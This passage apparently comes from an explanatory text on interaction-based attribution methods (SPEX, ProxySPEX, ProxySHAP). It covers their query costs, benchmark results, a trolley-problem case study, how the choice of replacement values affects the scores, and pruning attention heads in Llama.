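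The total is about 3 · 256 · 5 · log₂(n) queries, or roughly 25,500 for 100 features and 38,300 for 1,000. For 100 features, this is far fewer than the roughly 79 million possible sets of up to five features, but it is still a lot of computation to explain one answer from a large model.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two question-answering data sets, HotpotQA and DROP. They masked random parts of each input and used R² to measure how well each method's surrogate predicted the model's output. For long inputs, SPEX was up to about 20% better than methods that score single features. For short inputs, where they could also run the methods that list every interaction, SPEX was about as accurate as the best of those methods.

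HotpotQA's annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question, so SPEX's results can also be compared with human judgement. In one text of 128 sentences, the most important three-way interaction that SPEX found consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. Across the data set, its top-ranked interactions overlapped more with the marked sentences than those of Faith-Shap and a similar index did. But the measure is the share of an interaction's sentences that annotators had marked, so a single marked sentence also gets full credit. It therefore tests whether SPEX finds relevant sentences, but not whether the model combines them as SPEX reports. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) raises the related concern that the annotations are a flat list, while SPEX returns groups.

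In a case study, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. Shapley values for single words attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", but SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever", which together suggest the original puzzle. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model may be overfitted to the original. Rewording the four words and asking again would directly test this explanation.

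### ProxySPEX

ProxySPEX needs fewer queries because it also assumes that important interactions contain smaller important interactions. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 inputs each from a sentiment model and an image-captioning task. They took the sets of features with the largest Fourier coefficients, removed one feature at a time from each set, and counted how often the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest. The share was consistently above 80%.

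Gradient-boosted trees, an ensemble in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, are good at learning functions with this structure. ProxySPEX therefore uses them as an intermediate surrogate:

1. It masks random subsets of the input and queries the language model.
2. It trains boosted trees to predict the model's output from the masks.
3. It calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, which requires no further queries, and keeps the largest ones. About 200 were enough to preserve the accuracy of the fit.
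4. If cross-validation shows an improvement, it fits those coefficients again to the original outputs.

The experiments used α·n·log₂(n) queries, with α between 2 and 8. The table gives the resulting range for each data set.

| Data set | Features | Number of features | Queries per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Words | 256–512 | 4,096–36,864 |
| DROP | Words | 256–512 | 4,096–36,864 |
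| HotpotQA | Sentences | 64–128 | 768–7,168 |
| MS-COCO | Image patches and caption words | 60–85 | about 700–4,400 |

The models were DistilBERT for the reviews, CLIP for the captioned images and a version of Llama 3 for the questions. Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with the lasso, which fits a linear surrogate much like LIME's but without the distance weights. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful on average. It kept improving with more queries while the lasso levelled off, as would be expected if the lasso's remaining error came from interactions. ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the queries, but it ran only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP, because training the trees also takes time.

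These figures describe random masks, which, like LIME's image samples, nearly always hide about half of the input. A second test, closer to the question a user would ask, started from the full input, removed the group of features that was most influential according to each surrogate, and measured the change in output. Removing the group identified using ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing the one identified using the lasso.

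The assumption about smaller interactions can fail. Butler and colleagues built a function from ten five-feature interactions and none of the smaller interactions within them, and the boosted trees performed poorly on it. XOR has the same structure on a smaller scale. Its only nonzero Fourier coefficients are ½ for the empty set and −½ for the pair, so neither feature alone helps predict the output, and splitting a tree on either one first doesn't reduce its error. AND is easier because each single feature has a coefficient as large in magnitude as the pair's. The direct evidence for the assumption comes from the two smaller models. For Llama, the evidence is indirect and comes from how well the trees fit.

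### ProxySHAP

ProxySHAP, the method of Thies and colleagues, also trains boosted trees on masked inputs but calculates Shapley and Banzhaf interactions directly from the leaves. An input reaches a leaf only if certain features are on and certain others are off, so each leaf is a product of terms such as z₁ and (1 − z₂). The exact tree for the average of two features gives

z₁z₂ + ½z₁(1 − z₂) + ½(1 − z₁)z₂ = ½z₁ + ½z₂

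The product terms cancel, so the tree's interaction is correctly zero even though both features lie on every path. A closed formula does an equivalent calculation without multiplying out each leaf. ProxySPEX's Fourier step can take time proportional to 4 to the power of the tree's depth, while for each interaction, the closed formula takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

The trees' predictions may still differ from the model's outputs. ProxySHAP can correct for this by applying the sampling estimator to the difference. Because that estimator is noisy for larger groups, the correction sometimes makes the result worse. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of queries is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹.

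ProxySHAP was tested on 54 data sets of tables, images, text, graphs and captioned images. Where the exact interactions were known, its error was lower than that of ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude. Many of the models for tabular data were boosted trees, which could favour a method based on trees, but ProxySHAP kept its advantage on neural networks. It also did better than ProxySPEX on 200 captioned images, using 1,000 to 100,000 queries to CLIP. On those images, the correction made the calculation take about ten times as long without improving the result.

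This is strong evidence that ProxySHAP estimates the chosen index well. It does not help a user decide which index to choose.

### What counts as removing a feature

Every score in this family also depends on what replaces a missing feature, just as integrated gradients depends on its baseline. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the interaction is (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the replacement values:

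| Replacement for x₁ | Replacement for x₂ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | −1 |

The model and the input are the same in every row, but the interaction can disappear or change sign. More queries cannot resolve this.

SPEX and ProxySPEX replace the words they remove with a placeholder token. When the model's output is a generated answer, they measure how likely the model is to produce that same answer from the masked text. The interactions they find therefore concern the answer's exact wording. If the model gives the same answer in different words after masking, it can appear to have lost information that it still uses.

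### Reading and using the results

A list of 200 coefficients is much longer than LIME's usual list of up to ten features, and a group of four words is harder to interpret than a single word. Kang and colleagues note that going through interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues note that interactions are harder to understand than single-feature scores. Both call for better visualisation.

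There is little evidence from users. *LIMEtree* includes a pilot study with eight people, too few to establish whether rules or weights are more useful. The 2016 LIME experiments with people used lists of single words and highlighted image patches, so they provide little evidence about groups of features. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* reports that SPEX helps detect correct or faulty reasoning but does not show how to improve a model.

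Interactions don't have to be readable when a program uses them, for example to prune a model. Butler and colleagues treated the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama 3.1 8B as features and measured the model's accuracy on history questions with random subsets of heads switched off. They then used the surrogate to decide which heads to keep. At every level of pruning they tried, the heads chosen by ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy on new questions than the heads chosen by the lasso or the best of 5,000 random subsets. Each set of layers required 5,000 evaluations, which took about two and a half hours on one H100 graphics processor.

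Measuring interactions may be unnecessary for a simpler version of this task. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the five heads in the same model that matter most for arithmetic word problems. A method that scores heads individually searched all 1,024 heads with 300 evaluations and did about as well as ProxySPEX, which searched 96 heads with 500. ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its original evaluation budget, so it might do better with more. Finding a few heads that each have a large effect is a first-order problem, but deciding which of many heads can be removed together depends on whether they duplicate each other.
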